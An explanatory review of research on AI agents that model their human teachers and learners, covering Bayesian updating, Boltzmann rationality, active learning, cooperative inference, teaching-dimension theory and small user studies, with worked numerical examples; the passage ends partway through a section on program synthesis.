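# Do AI agents that model human teachers and learners learn faster, explain better and work more reliably?

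## What does it mean for an AI agent to model its teacher or its learner?

An AI agent that learns from people has to infer what they want from what they do. To do this it uses a human model, the part of the agent that predicts what a person will do given what the person wants or believes. The simplest human model assumes that people's answers are true. Richer models allow for people who make mistakes, who choose their answers to influence the machine, or who have their own beliefs about what the machine already knows. Some researchers in machine learning and robotics argue that richer models let an agent learn from fewer answers and make the agent easier to understand. But richer models are also easier to get wrong and take more computation to run.

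*The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning* (Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses the running example of a car-shopping site that shows a customer two cars and asks which one suits them better. Suppose the customer wants to spend about $40,000 and, after a run of cheap suggestions, the site offers one car at $20,000 and one at $65,000. The $20,000 car is slightly closer to the customer's budget. But the customer suspects that the site has classed them as a bargain hunter, so they click on the $65,000 car to get more expensive suggestions next.

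If the site takes the click literally, it shifts towards ideal prices above $42,500, the midpoint between the two offers. This moves it out of the bargain range, as the customer hoped, but too far, because it now treats the click as stronger evidence for $60,000 than for $40,000. A site whose human model allows for steering can also consider that someone who wants a $40,000 car, and is tired of cheap suggestions, would have clicked the same way. It therefore keeps $40,000 as a possibility, which the next question can test.

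Here the customer is the teacher and the site is the learner, even if the customer isn't trying to teach it anything. A literal teacher answers truthfully, or does the task, without trying to inform the learner. An informative teacher chooses answers or examples for their effect on the learner. A literal learner is an agent that assumes its teacher is literal, while a teacher-aware learner assumes its teacher is informative and interprets the teacher's choices accordingly.

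An agent can also be the teacher. An agent that explains a recommendation to a person needs a model of what that person already believes. So does a robot that tries to make its next move easy to guess. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) describes agents that model people's beliefs about their intentions and choose actions that make those intentions easier to infer. Some agents are both teacher and learner. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a program that learns a card-sorting rule from a person and also tracks what the person thinks it has learned. When what the person thinks appears to differ from what the program has learned, the program tells the person which alternative it has not yet ruled out.

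### What one answer tells the agent

Many of these agents learn by Bayesian updating. The agent holds a belief, meaning a list of possibilities with a probability for each. When the person answers a question, the agent multiplies each probability by the chance that the person would have given that answer if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the site recognises only two kinds of customer, and starts with a 70% probability that this one is a bargain hunter and a 30% probability that this one is a luxury buyer. Its human model predicts that a bargain hunter would pick the $65,000 car one time in ten, and a luxury buyer eight times in ten. When the customer picks that car, the site computes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the bargain hunter and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the luxury buyer, then divides each by their sum, 0.31. The new probabilities are 23% for the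 bargain hunter and 77% for the luxury buyer. The site observed only the click and took the "one in ten" and "eight in ten" from its human model, so a different human model would have given a different result.

Designers usually derive such figures from Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the general form. In the simplest case, the probability that a person chooses option c from a set of options is

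P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The reward r(c) measures how good option c is for that person, and β (beta) measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option. With only two options, the formula depends on nothing but the difference in reward:

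P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r₁ − r₂))).

If the cheap car is worth 2.2 units more to a bargain hunter and β is 1, the bargain hunter picks it 90% of the time, as in the example. The luxury buyer's 80% means the luxury car is worth about 1.4 units more to that buyer. If we halve β to represent a more careless customer, the same click raises the probability of a luxury buyer from 30% to only 53%, because a careless customer's click is weaker evidence.

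*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes this as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The two-option form also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of tuning language models on people's comparisons of their outputs. The model's core assumption, which goes back to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959, is that how strongly a person favours one option over another does not depend on what else is on offer. That assumption fails when options resemble each other. If a customer is torn between a hatchback and a sports car, the formula gives each 50%. If the same hatchback is then offered in another colour, the formula gives each car a third, so the hatchbacks' combined share rises to 67%, although a new colour should hardly make anyone less keen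 on the sports car.

A single fixed β is a simplification too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β wherever a cognitive bias is likely to distort people's judgement, so that those answers count for less. Keurulainen and colleagues object instead that Boltzmann rationality describes how people respond to the task but leaves out anything they may think about the system collecting their answers.

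### Choosing the next question

The site in the example also decides what to ask. This is active learning, in which the learner chooses the data it learns from. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the key idea as being that this choice can make the learner more accurate with fewer labelled examples. In one common method, the agent calculates how much each possible answer to a question would reduce its uncertainty, weights each reduction by the probability of that answer, and adds up the results. It does this for every candidate question and asks the one with the highest total.

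Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The site's starting belief of 70% to 30% has about 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and the question about the two cars removes about 0.35 bits on average. A question that both kinds of customer would answer the same way removes no uncertainty.

Choosing good questions saves a lot of data by itself. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selected which language-model responses to send for comparison, and matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) aimed a robot's questions at the features that a person's earlier teaching had left unclear. In simulation, this beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. To show that a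 more elaborate human model saves data, researchers should therefore compare it with a capable active learner rather than one that asks at random.

However, a learner that chooses its own two-way comparisons gains at most one bit per answer on average, because it does not know in advance which way the answer will go. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) restate this known result in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*. A teacher who knows the goal can pick an example that rules out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but to find one, the teacher needs an idea of what the learner still considers possible. People may form this idea unprompted. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Modeling Human Behavior*, note that a human teacher who watches a learner progress could use their understanding of the learner to supply more informative samples.

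### Five levels

Keurulainen and colleagues sort these possibilities into levels, with people at the odd levels and agents at the even ones. From level 2 upwards, each person or agent models the one at the level below.

A level 1 teacher is literal. The answer depends on the question and on what the person wants, but not on what the agent believes.

A level 2 agent models that person. It is the literal learner in the calculations above. It updates its belief as though every answer were literal and asks questions only to get information.

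A level 3 person also models the agent. If a site keeps comparing cheap cars, the person can infer that it has probably classed them as a bargain hunter. They can then choose the answer that most raises the probability the site assigns to the truth. The customer who clicked on the $65,000 car was acting at level 3. Even a literal learner gained something from that click, because its estimate moved out of the bargain range.

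A level 4 agent models a level 3 person, which makes it a teacher-aware learner. It can work out why the person answered as they did, and so avoid the overshoot. It can also ask questions that show the person what it believes, so that it learns and explains itself in the same exchange. Keurulainen and colleagues score each candidate question by the probability that a level 3 person would give to the agent's actual belief after seeing the question. The agent can then trade this score off against the information it expects from the answer.

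A level 5 person knows that a question can serve either purpose and tries to work out which one the agent intends. If the answer is obvious, the agent would learn almost nothing from it, whatever it believed, so the person can take the question as rhetorical. Formally, the person compares the probability that a level 2 agent would ask the question with the probability that a level 4 agent would. The sequence can continue, since a level 6 agent might ask an obvious question so that the person notices the hint.

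Level 3 behaviour also occurs in practice. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024), 750 people used a custom music player after hearing different accounts of how it learned their tastes. Those told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half of the participants also reported steering recommendation systems in daily life. This is good evidence that people adapt to what they think a system does, but weaker evidence for the exact level 3 formula, in which a person works out the best possible answer. A sizeable share of participants said that they did not try to steer at all.

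Steering can also hurt performance. Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski simulated users who helped a program search for the best option (in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Users who understood the program correctly led it to better results than truthful scores did, but users who misunderstood it made its performance worse.

### Where the idea comes from

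Research on agents that model other agents is about as old as game theory. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces it to "fictitious play", a 1951 method in which each player predicts the other's next move from how often that player has made each move before. In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers developed formal models of nested beliefs, such as "I believe that you believe".

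Psychology contributed the concept of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others, including beliefs about oneself. The term comes from a 1978 paper on chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Cognitive science contributed a theory of teaching as mutual reasoning, which Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths described in 2014. In this theory, the teacher selects examples to help the learner, and the learner draws conclusions from the fact that the teacher selected them.

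In *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) applied these ideas to the design of interactive systems. They proposed an earlier four-level scale, which ran from a fixed model of the user to a user who plans around a system that is itself adapting. In a small test, ten people played a version of Twenty Questions against two programs and did better with the one that expected them to plan their answers. Keurulainen and colleagues then applied the idea to active learning and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. Two years later, *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) still called the potential of active learning in this area "severely undertapped".

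### The claim and how to test it

Keurulainen and colleagues write that agents with such human models could make future machine learning systems more sample-efficient, explainable, safe and reliable. They present this as a long-term goal and measure none of these four qualities. Their one experiment is a simulation, without human participants, in which a modelled customer infers a site's belief from its questions. They think tests with real people should come before anyone builds a level 3 human model into a level 4 agent.

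Sample efficiency is the easiest of the four to measure. It is how few examples, answers or labels an agent needs to reach a given level of performance, so a test can set that level and count how many the agent uses. Mirenzi and Admoni set it at an alignment score of 0.8, where 1 means the learner is certain of the true goal. A simulated learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature of the task. It needed about 0.8 rounds with simulated teachers who knew both the goal and the learner's exact belief, and about 1.1 when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons. The reduction thus depended heavily on how accurately the teachers modeled the learner.

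Explainability is how well a person can understand and predict an agent. The most direct test gives people an explanation, asks them what the agent will do or what it has learned, and scores their answers. Ratings are easier to collect but can diverge from behaviour. Callaghan and colleagues analysed data from 30 participants, who taught more informatively and found the program's feedback more useful when it modelled their beliefs. However, the participants reported no significant gain in confidence that they understood what the program had learned. People may also be content with a false explanation. Marie Bauer and colleagues, in the volume that Alon and colleagues edited, reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction, none of which had checked whether the explanations matched the robot's actual reasoning.

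Safety is harder to define, and Keurulainen and colleagues give no definition. A workable measure is how often an agent, during or after learning, does something that the person would have forbidden or stopped. Jeon and colleagues show one way a model of the person could help. They treat switching a robot off as a person's choice between "off" and letting it carry on, so the robot can infer that its plan was bad and avoid similar ones.

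An agent is reliable if it keeps performing well with people and in situations that its designers did not fit it to. Researchers can test this by fitting the human model to one group of people, or to simulated users, and then measuring the agent's performance with another group. A detailed human model probably carries the most risk here, because it may not match how people behave, a problem called misspecification. If the customer in the opening example had wanted the $65,000 car, a site whose model assumed steering would have discounted an honest answer.

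A richer human model takes more computation. A level 2 agent that considers 1,000 possible preferences updates 1,000 probabilities after each answer. A level 4 agent must also consider what the person may think the agent believes. If that also has 1,000 possibilities, the agent has a million combinations to work through, and it must repeat much of the work for every question it might ask. Keurulainen and colleagues expect that approximations will eventually be necessary. Callaghan and colleagues reduced the computation by tracking nested beliefs without planning ahead over them, but they still name computational complexity as an obstacle to larger tasks. In *Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (2024), an agent with a fairly simple user model needed about a minute to plan each action, which is too slow to work with a person in real time.

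## Why can one example tell an agent more if it models the teacher?

A teacher-aware learner learns more from an example because it considers what the teacher could have shown instead. If the teacher had a clearer example of some idea and did not use it, they probably meant a different one. A literal learner misses this evidence because it only checks which ideas the example contradicts.

### One string and four patterns

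Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, give a case small enough to work through by hand. A user wants a program to find a regular expression, which is a formula describing a set of text strings. The user shows the program one string that the formula should match. The program considers four patterns:

- "single 0": the string 0 and nothing else
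- "0s, one 1": one or more 0s followed by exactly one 1
- "two 0s, 1s": two 0s followed by one or more 1s
- "0s, any 1s": one or more 0s followed by any number of 1s, or by none

The user can show the string 01, 0, 001 or 00. A literal learner treats all the patterns that match the string as equally likely. The string 01 matches two patterns, so each gets a probability of 1/2. The same rule gives the other rows:

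| String shown | single 0 | 0s, one 1 | two 0s, 1s | 0s, any 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 001 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Next, we model an informative teacher, who has one pattern in mind and favours strings that would lead the literal learner to it. We divide each number by its column total to get the teacher's probabilities. The column for "0s, one 1" adds up to 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, so a teacher of that pattern shows 01 with probability 1/2 ÷ 5/6 = 0.60 and 001 with probability 0.40. The column for "0s, any 1s" adds up to 7/3, so a teacher of that pattern shows 01 with probability 1/2 ÷ 7/3 = 0.21.

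| String shown | single 0 | 0s, one 1 | two 0s, 1s | 0s, any 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The teacher-aware learner now divides each number in this second table by the total of its row. The row for the string 01 adds up to 0.60 + 0.21 = 0.81, so the 0.60 becomes 0.60 ÷ 0.81 = 0.74.

| String shown | single 0 | 0s, one 1 | two 0s, 1s | 0s, any 1s |
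|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After seeing the string 01, a literal learner assigns 50% probability to each of two patterns, while a teacher-aware learner assigns 74% to "0s, one 1" and 26% to "0s, any 1s". A user who wanted "0s, any 1s" would have shown 01 only about one time in five, because 00 matches that pattern and no other. A user who wanted "0s, one 1" had no better string than 01.

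Part of this shift doesn't depend on the teacher being helpful. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) separates helpful teaching from "strong sampling", in which someone picks at random among the true examples of an idea. Two of the four strings match "0s, one 1" and all four match "0s, any 1s". A random pick is therefore twice as likely to produce 01 under "0s, one 1", which alone moves the belief to 67% for that idea and 33% for the other.

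The average over all four patterns gives a similar result. If the user is an informative teacher, a literal learner gives the right pattern an average probability of 49%, compared with 61% for a learner that assumes random true examples and 64% for the teacher-aware learner. In this small case, a simple model of the human provides most of the improvement.

### Teachers and learners who reason about each other

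Shafto and his co-authors were modelling how people teach. They write the reasoning as two linked formulas, where h is the idea being taught, d is the data the teacher shows, and ∝ means "in proportion to":

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

The first formula describes a teacher who prefers data that would make the learner believe the right idea. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with the exponent α (alpha) in place of β and the logarithm of the learner's belief as the reward. The tables above use α = 1. The second formula is Bayesian updating, where P(h) is the learner's belief before seeing the data.

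Shafto and colleagues illustrate the result with a game in which a teacher marks points to show a learner where a hidden rectangle lies. If the teacher may mark two points inside it, the model predicts opposite corners, and the students in their experiment tended to choose those too. A learner who expects corners can draw the tightest rectangle around the two points. Without that expectation, many larger rectangles would fit equally well.

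Each formula depends on the other, so Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who picks data at random. They work out what a learner would conclude, then what a teacher would show that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The two formulas usually have more than one solution, so the starting point affects which one this procedure reaches.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, studied what happens as this recursion continues. They call the recursion cooperative inference. If α is 1 and all ideas and examples start out equally likely, it divides rows by their totals, then columns, then rows again, as in the tables. Mathematicians call this procedure the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. Continuing it for the string 01 raises the belief in "0s, one 1" from 0.74 to 0.81 in the next round and 0.85 in the one after.

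With enough rounds it approaches 1. Yang and colleagues prove that when a table has as many examples as ideas, the recursion ends in perfect communication if and only if there is only one way to give each idea its own fitting example. The four patterns meet this condition because only 0 fits "single 0" and only 001 fits "two 0s, 1s", which leaves 01 for "0s, one 1" and 00 for "0s, any 1s".

If examples can be paired with ideas in several ways, a teacher and learner cannot choose between the pairings just by reasoning about each other. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, describe a case with three ideas and three examples, in which two of the examples fit the same two ideas equally well. The learner can only guess between those two ideas, so it is right two-thirds of the time across all three. To do better, the teacher and learner would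 need a separate convention for which example goes with which idea. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that the average success rate is at least one divided by the number of possible pairings.

They also prove that the recursion always settles, even if the numbers of examples and ideas differ. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) shows that a version of it works when some ideas and examples start out more likely than others. But settling can take many rounds. In the simplest case, with two ideas and two examples, the learner is only 99% sure after 50 rounds.

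All of these results assume that the teacher and the learner start from the same table and both carry out the recursion. Wang and colleagues show that small disagreements about the table have limited effects. In one of their three-by-three examples, changing an entry from 0 to 0.1 moves the final probabilities by at most 0.044, and changing it to 0.5 moves them by at most 0.155. However, the change is not guaranteed to stay in proportion to the disagreement in general. The result also doesn't cover teachers who don't reason this way at all, which may be true of real people.

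Teaching over several rounds requires even more shared knowledge. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), the teacher and learner rescale their common table before every example, so both must know the learner's initial beliefs and every example given since.

### Ten questions, two examples or one

An agent can learn from fewer examples by asking good questions, by having a helpful teacher or by modelling that teacher. A simple task shows how these differ. Suppose a site lists 999 cars in order of price, and a customer would consider every car up to some price limit. The limit can fall in 1,000 places: below the cheapest car, between two neighbouring cars, or above the most expensive one. The site has to find which place is correct.

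If the site asks about cars at random, it can't determine the limit until it has asked about the nearest car on each side. When the limit falls inside the list, the site must ask about roughly 667 cars on average.

An active learner asks about the car in the middle, then keeps asking about the middle of whichever half remains. Each answer halves the possibilities, so ten questions are enough. The site needs to assume nothing about the customer except that they answer truthfully. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, makes the same comparison for approximate answers. After n examples, the error is about 1/n if the examples are random and about 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses them.

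A customer who knows the limit can do better by naming the most expensive car they would consider and the cheapest one they wouldn't. Those two examples are enough to identify the limit, even if the site takes them literally.

If the site also knows that the customer always names the most expensive car they would consider, one example is enough. (A customer who would consider none of the cars can reject the cheapest.) Suppose the customer names the 400th car. A literal learner concludes only that the limit is somewhere above that car, which leaves 600 possible places, while a teacher-aware learner concludes that it is directly above that car.

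One example can tell the agent so much because the customer chose it from 999 cars. That choice carries almost ten bits of information, compared with at most one for a yes-or-no answer.

In this task, asking good questions cuts the number of examples a learner needs from 667 to ten, and having a knowledgeable teacher cuts it to two. Modeling the teacher accounts only for the final reduction from two to one. To measure that effect in an experiment, researchers need to give a literal learner and a teacher-aware learner the same examples from the same teacher.

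The last step matters more when the teacher has fewer examples to choose from. Yang and colleagues describe a case with three possible cut points. A teacher who can use any pair of examples always leads a literal learner to the right cut point. With only three of the six pairs available, the literal learner's success rate drops to 61%. Their theorem implies that full cooperative inference would bring it back to 100%, because there is only one way to match the three pairs to the three cut points.

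A teacher can also convey more than an answer's literal content when the learner asks all the questions. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two options. A learner that assumes the teacher is steering it with perfect consistency can identify the better option from a single answer, while a learner that takes each answer literally must try both options several times.

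### How much a convention can save

Learning theorists have measures for the two-example and one-example cases. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a set of possible rules as the number of examples a teacher needs to teach the hardest rule in the set to a learner that only discards rules the examples contradict. For the price limits, the teaching dimension is two.

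Their definition requires the examples to work for every learner of this kind. Otherwise the teacher and learner could agree on a code in advance, such as "the 17th car stands for the 17th rule", and one example would often be enough regardless of what it showed. A person teaching a machine usually has no such code.

The teaching dimension can be very large even for simple rules. Suppose a customer objects to at most one of 1,000 features. If they object to one, naming it is enough for the agent to finish the site. But if they object to none, a literal learner has to be told that each of the 1,000 features is fine. Goldman and Kearns prove that the number of examples needed is always less than the number of possible rules. There are 1,001 possible rules here, so 1,000 examples is the maximum.

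Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning*, point out that a cooperative learner could stop after the first "this one is fine", because a customer with an objection would have named it. They looked for general strategies that produce this kind of reasoning without a code, and one of them leads to the recursive teaching dimension. It works by sorting the rules into layers:

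1. Find the rules that need the fewest examples and set them aside.
2. Work out how many examples the remaining rules need now that they have fewer competitors.
3. Set aside the easiest of those, and continue until no rules are left.

The recursive teaching dimension is the largest number of examples that any layer needs. With the 1,000 features, the rules with one objection form the first layer and need one example each, which leaves only the "no objection" rule. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 1,000. It is also 1 for the price limits, because removing the two extreme limits makes the next pair the new extremes, and so on towards the middle. A learner that knows the layers looks at the rules that fit the examples and picks the one in the latest layer.

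Zilles and colleagues also describe a more intuitive strategy, in which the teacher shows only enough of a rule's full set of examples to distinguish it from every other rule's set. This strategy also needs only one example to teach a price limit, but extra examples can make it fail. Suppose the limit lies directly above the 400th car, and the customer accepts that car but then adds, truthfully, that they would reject the 402nd. The first example points to a limit above the 400th car and the second to a limit above the 401st. Both limits fit both examples, so the learner can't tell which one the customer meant. The layered strategy doesn't have this problem, because extra true examples never change the learner's conclusion. This helps with human teachers, who are likely to add examples they don't need.

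The savings vary widely with the task. Zilles and colleagues show that two examples are always enough to teach a rule that combines any number of yes-or-no conditions with "and". The teacher shows two acceptable items that differ in every feature that doesn't matter, and the learner concludes that whatever stayed the same is required. With ten features, the teaching dimension is 1,024. But that figure comes from a single rule that no item can satisfy, so the typical saving is far smaller than the drop from 1,024 to two suggests.

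If a teacher and learner share a good convention, the number of examples they need has a general ceiling based on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, a standard measure of how many random examples a learner needs. The VC dimension is the largest number of items that the rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no. It is 1 for the price limits, since no limit accepts the more expensive of two cars and rejects the cheaper. Goldman and Kearns found that the ordinary teaching dimension can be much larger or smaller than the VC dimension. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) showed that the recursive teaching dimension is closely connected to the VC dimension.

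A teaching convention has a clash if two rules each fit the examples meant for the other. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) shows that there is always a convention without clashes that needs no more examples than the VC dimension.

As Simon and Telle (2026) explain in *Matching based Parameters*, a convention has to assign each rule its own set of labelled examples, so we can find the minimum number of examples by counting the available sets. Suppose a customer may like or dislike each of 20 features independently, which allows just over a million combinations. There are fewer than 600,000 sets of five or fewer labelled examples, so any convention needs at least six examples for some customers. A site that asks about every feature needs 20 questions.

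These figures also assume a teacher who can find the best examples. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest set of examples for a literal learner is equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which has no known fast exact solution. For this reason alone, human teachers will often use more examples than the theoretical minimum.

### When it helps to watch the learner

In these counts, the teacher can prepare all the examples in advance. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) studied how much a teacher gains by adapting to the learner in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*. They compared a teacher who sees the learner's current guess before choosing each example with one who knows only the learner's initial guess.

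Some standard learners need the same number of examples from either teacher. Chen and colleagues prove this for two kinds of learner that discard every contradicted rule. One picks at random from the remaining rules, and the other picks according to a fixed ranking. The number is the same because the examples still needed do not depend on the learner's current guess. In the price-limit task, for example, the two cars on either side of the limit are enough whatever the literal learner is guessing.

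Adapting does help if the learner prefers to change its guess as little as possible. In one task, the teacher must teach a shape made up of one or two rectangles on a grid to a learner that prefers small edits to its current shape. A teacher that doesn't adapt needs more examples than one that does, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n / log n, where n is the number of grid squares in the learner's first guess. In another task, a learner searches a square grid for a target, is told only which locations are wrong, and moves to the nearest location not yet ruled out. The adaptive teacher then saves a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the grid's width.

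Adapting helps only if the learner's next guess depends on its current one and the learner sometimes has several equally good next guesses. Without such ties, a teacher who knows how the learner works could predict every guess without watching. Chen and colleagues consider it realistic that people learn in small steps, which suggests that tracking the learner helps an agent more when it teaches a person than when it teaches a program that just keeps a list of the remaining possibilities. But their adaptive teacher knows the learner's preferences exactly and sees every guess, while an agent explaining something to a person would have to infer both.

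## How many fewer answers and examples do people have to give?

The theoretical savings assume a teacher who knows exactly how the learner works. People usually don't know this, and they save less. In the two trials that reported how many examples people gave, a teacher-aware program needed about a third to two-fifths fewer examples on average than a literal one. In both, the person supplied examples and the program guessed the rule behind them. In an earlier experiment, the system picked every question and the person could only answer yes or no.

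### Answers that steer the next question

Peltola and colleagues built a system that searches for a target word. Each turn, it picks a word from a list and asks whether that word is relevant to the target. The system represents words as sets of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings, so an answer about one word is also evidence about words close to it in meaning. It has to balance asking about words that already look promising against trying words it has little evidence about. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

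An informative teacher picks the answer that will lead the system to better words, which turns answering into a planning problem:

- The state is the history of questions and answers so far, including the question now on the screen.
- The action is the answer, yes or no.
- The reward is the relevance of the words that the system asks about next.

After each answer, the system updates its belief and chooses another word, which creates a new state. A teacher who can predict this step can compare what would happen after a yes with what would happen after a no.

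Sometimes a teacher helps the system most by giving a false answer. In one example, ten options lie along a line, with a group of good options towards each end and the better group on the right. The system first asks about the sixth option, which has a 6% chance of being relevant, so a teacher who answers literally almost always says no. A teacher who thinks one question ahead says yes, because this makes the system more likely to try the better group next.

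A teacher-aware learner needs a formula for how such a teacher answers. Peltola and colleagues use the two-option form of Boltzmann rationality, but replace the reward with Q(answer), the total relevance the teacher can expect from later questions after giving that answer. Q(answer) depends on the target, so the system computes it for different possible targets before updating its belief.

In most of the experiments, the assumed teacher looks only one question ahead. Q(yes) is then the average relevance of the next word, weighted by how likely the system is to ask about each word after a yes. It leaves out the relevance of the current word, because the system has already asked about that word whichever answer the teacher gives. A yes therefore means that the next word is likely to be more relevant after a yes than after a no, rather than that the current word is relevant.

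This is why one answer can settle which of two options is better. Suppose the system knows nothing about words A and B and asks about A. A yes would raise the chance that it asks about A again to 65%, and a no would lower it to 35%. If A is more relevant than B by 0.5, expected relevance is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 higher after a yes than after a no. With β at 20, the value in the main simulations, the formula gives a 95% chance that the teacher says yes. If B is more relevant by the same amount, that chance is 5%. A single yes therefore moves the system from even odds to 95% confidence that A is better, and this confidence approaches 100% as β grows.

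A literal learner finds out only about A. It needs several answers about each word because, in this model, the truthful answer is sometimes no even for a relevant word.

### Matching the learner to the teacher

Peltola and colleagues ran 100 simulated searches for each combination of teacher and learner. In each search, they drew 100 words from a collection of 10,000, made one the target and let the system ask 30 questions. They set the literal teacher to say yes to the target about 98% of the time and to an unrelated word about 2% of the time. They measured the total relevance of the system's questions and how well it ranked the words by relevance.

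| Simulated teacher | What the learner assumes | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal teacher | Baseline |
| Informative | Literal teacher | Clearly better than the baseline |
| Informative | Informative teacher | Best |
| Literal | Informative teacher | Clearly worse than the baseline |
| Informative | Mixture of both | Close to the best |
| Literal | Mixture of both | Close to the baseline |

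The second and third rows show two separate sources of improvement. An informative teacher helps even a learner that takes every answer literally, and performance rises markedly again when the learner also models the teacher. In both rows, the simulated teacher plans as if the learner took its answers literally, so the second improvement comes from how the learner interprets the answers and which questions it then asks.

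The fourth row shows the risk of expecting steering from a literal teacher. Most words are irrelevant to any given target, so a literal teacher mostly says no, and the learner mistakes each no for a hint about where to go next.

To reduce this risk, Peltola and colleagues combined the two human models:

P(answer) = (1 − α) · P_literal(answer) + α · P_informative(answer)

The weight α (alpha) is the share of answers that the learner attributes to steering. (It is unrelated to the exponent α in the formulas for cooperative teaching.) The learner starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then estimates α along with the target. If the answers make more sense as truthful reports, its estimate of α falls and it behaves more like a literal learner. In the simulations, this protection had almost no downside. However, the simulated teachers always matched one of the two models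 in the mixture, and real people may match neither.

The pattern held with 500 words instead of 100, and with data on wines and leaves instead of words. Pairs that planned three or four questions ahead did even better. The advantages shrank when more of the words were relevant, because truthful answers then carried more information and steering a literal learner helped less. They also shrank when the teacher chose much less consistently. Performance then dropped markedly, even though the learner knew how inconsistent the teacher was.

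A good teacher can also greatly reduce the number of answers needed, even when the learner doesn't model the human. In another simulation, a learner that took each label literally had to sort white wines by quality. It could ask for labels from a pool of 2,000 wines, and its teacher could give false labels if they would improve its accuracy. After about 20 labels, the learner was almost as accurate as one trained on all 2,000. But this teacher knew every label in the pool and calculated how each answer would affect the learner's accuracy, which no person could do.

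### Ten people and twenty words

Peltola and colleagues then tested the word search with ten university students and researchers. Each participant saw a target word and answered up to 15 questions to help the system find it as fast as possible. They did this for 20 target words with two systems, one that took answers literally and one that used the mixture. The order was random, the first question for each target was the same, and participants didn't know which system they were using.

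The system with the mixture earned more reward on average, and the difference was significant at p < 0.01 after 12 questions. Reward is the summed relevance of the words the system asked about. A question about the target earned 1 point, and questions about other words earned noticeably less. The trial therefore shows that the system's questions got closer to the target faster, but not how many questions this saved.

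Ten people are enough to detect a consistent difference, because each of them used both systems 20 times, but not enough to show how much people vary. The list had only 20 words, and participants had a strong reason to steer the system because they could earn an extra cinema ticket if it found the target quickly. Peltola and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. Çelikok and colleagues reported a ten-person Twenty Questions test in the same year, but it may well be the same trial, since the two papers share authors, so it shouldn't count as a second result.

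### Showing a robot a pattern

When people choose their own examples, they can convey more with each one. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) tested this with patterns of coloured chickens, pigs and pebbles on a seven-by-seven grid. The participant sees a target pattern and places symbols on an empty grid, one at a time. After each symbol, a "robot" displays its best guess at the whole pattern, out of 17,976 possibilities.

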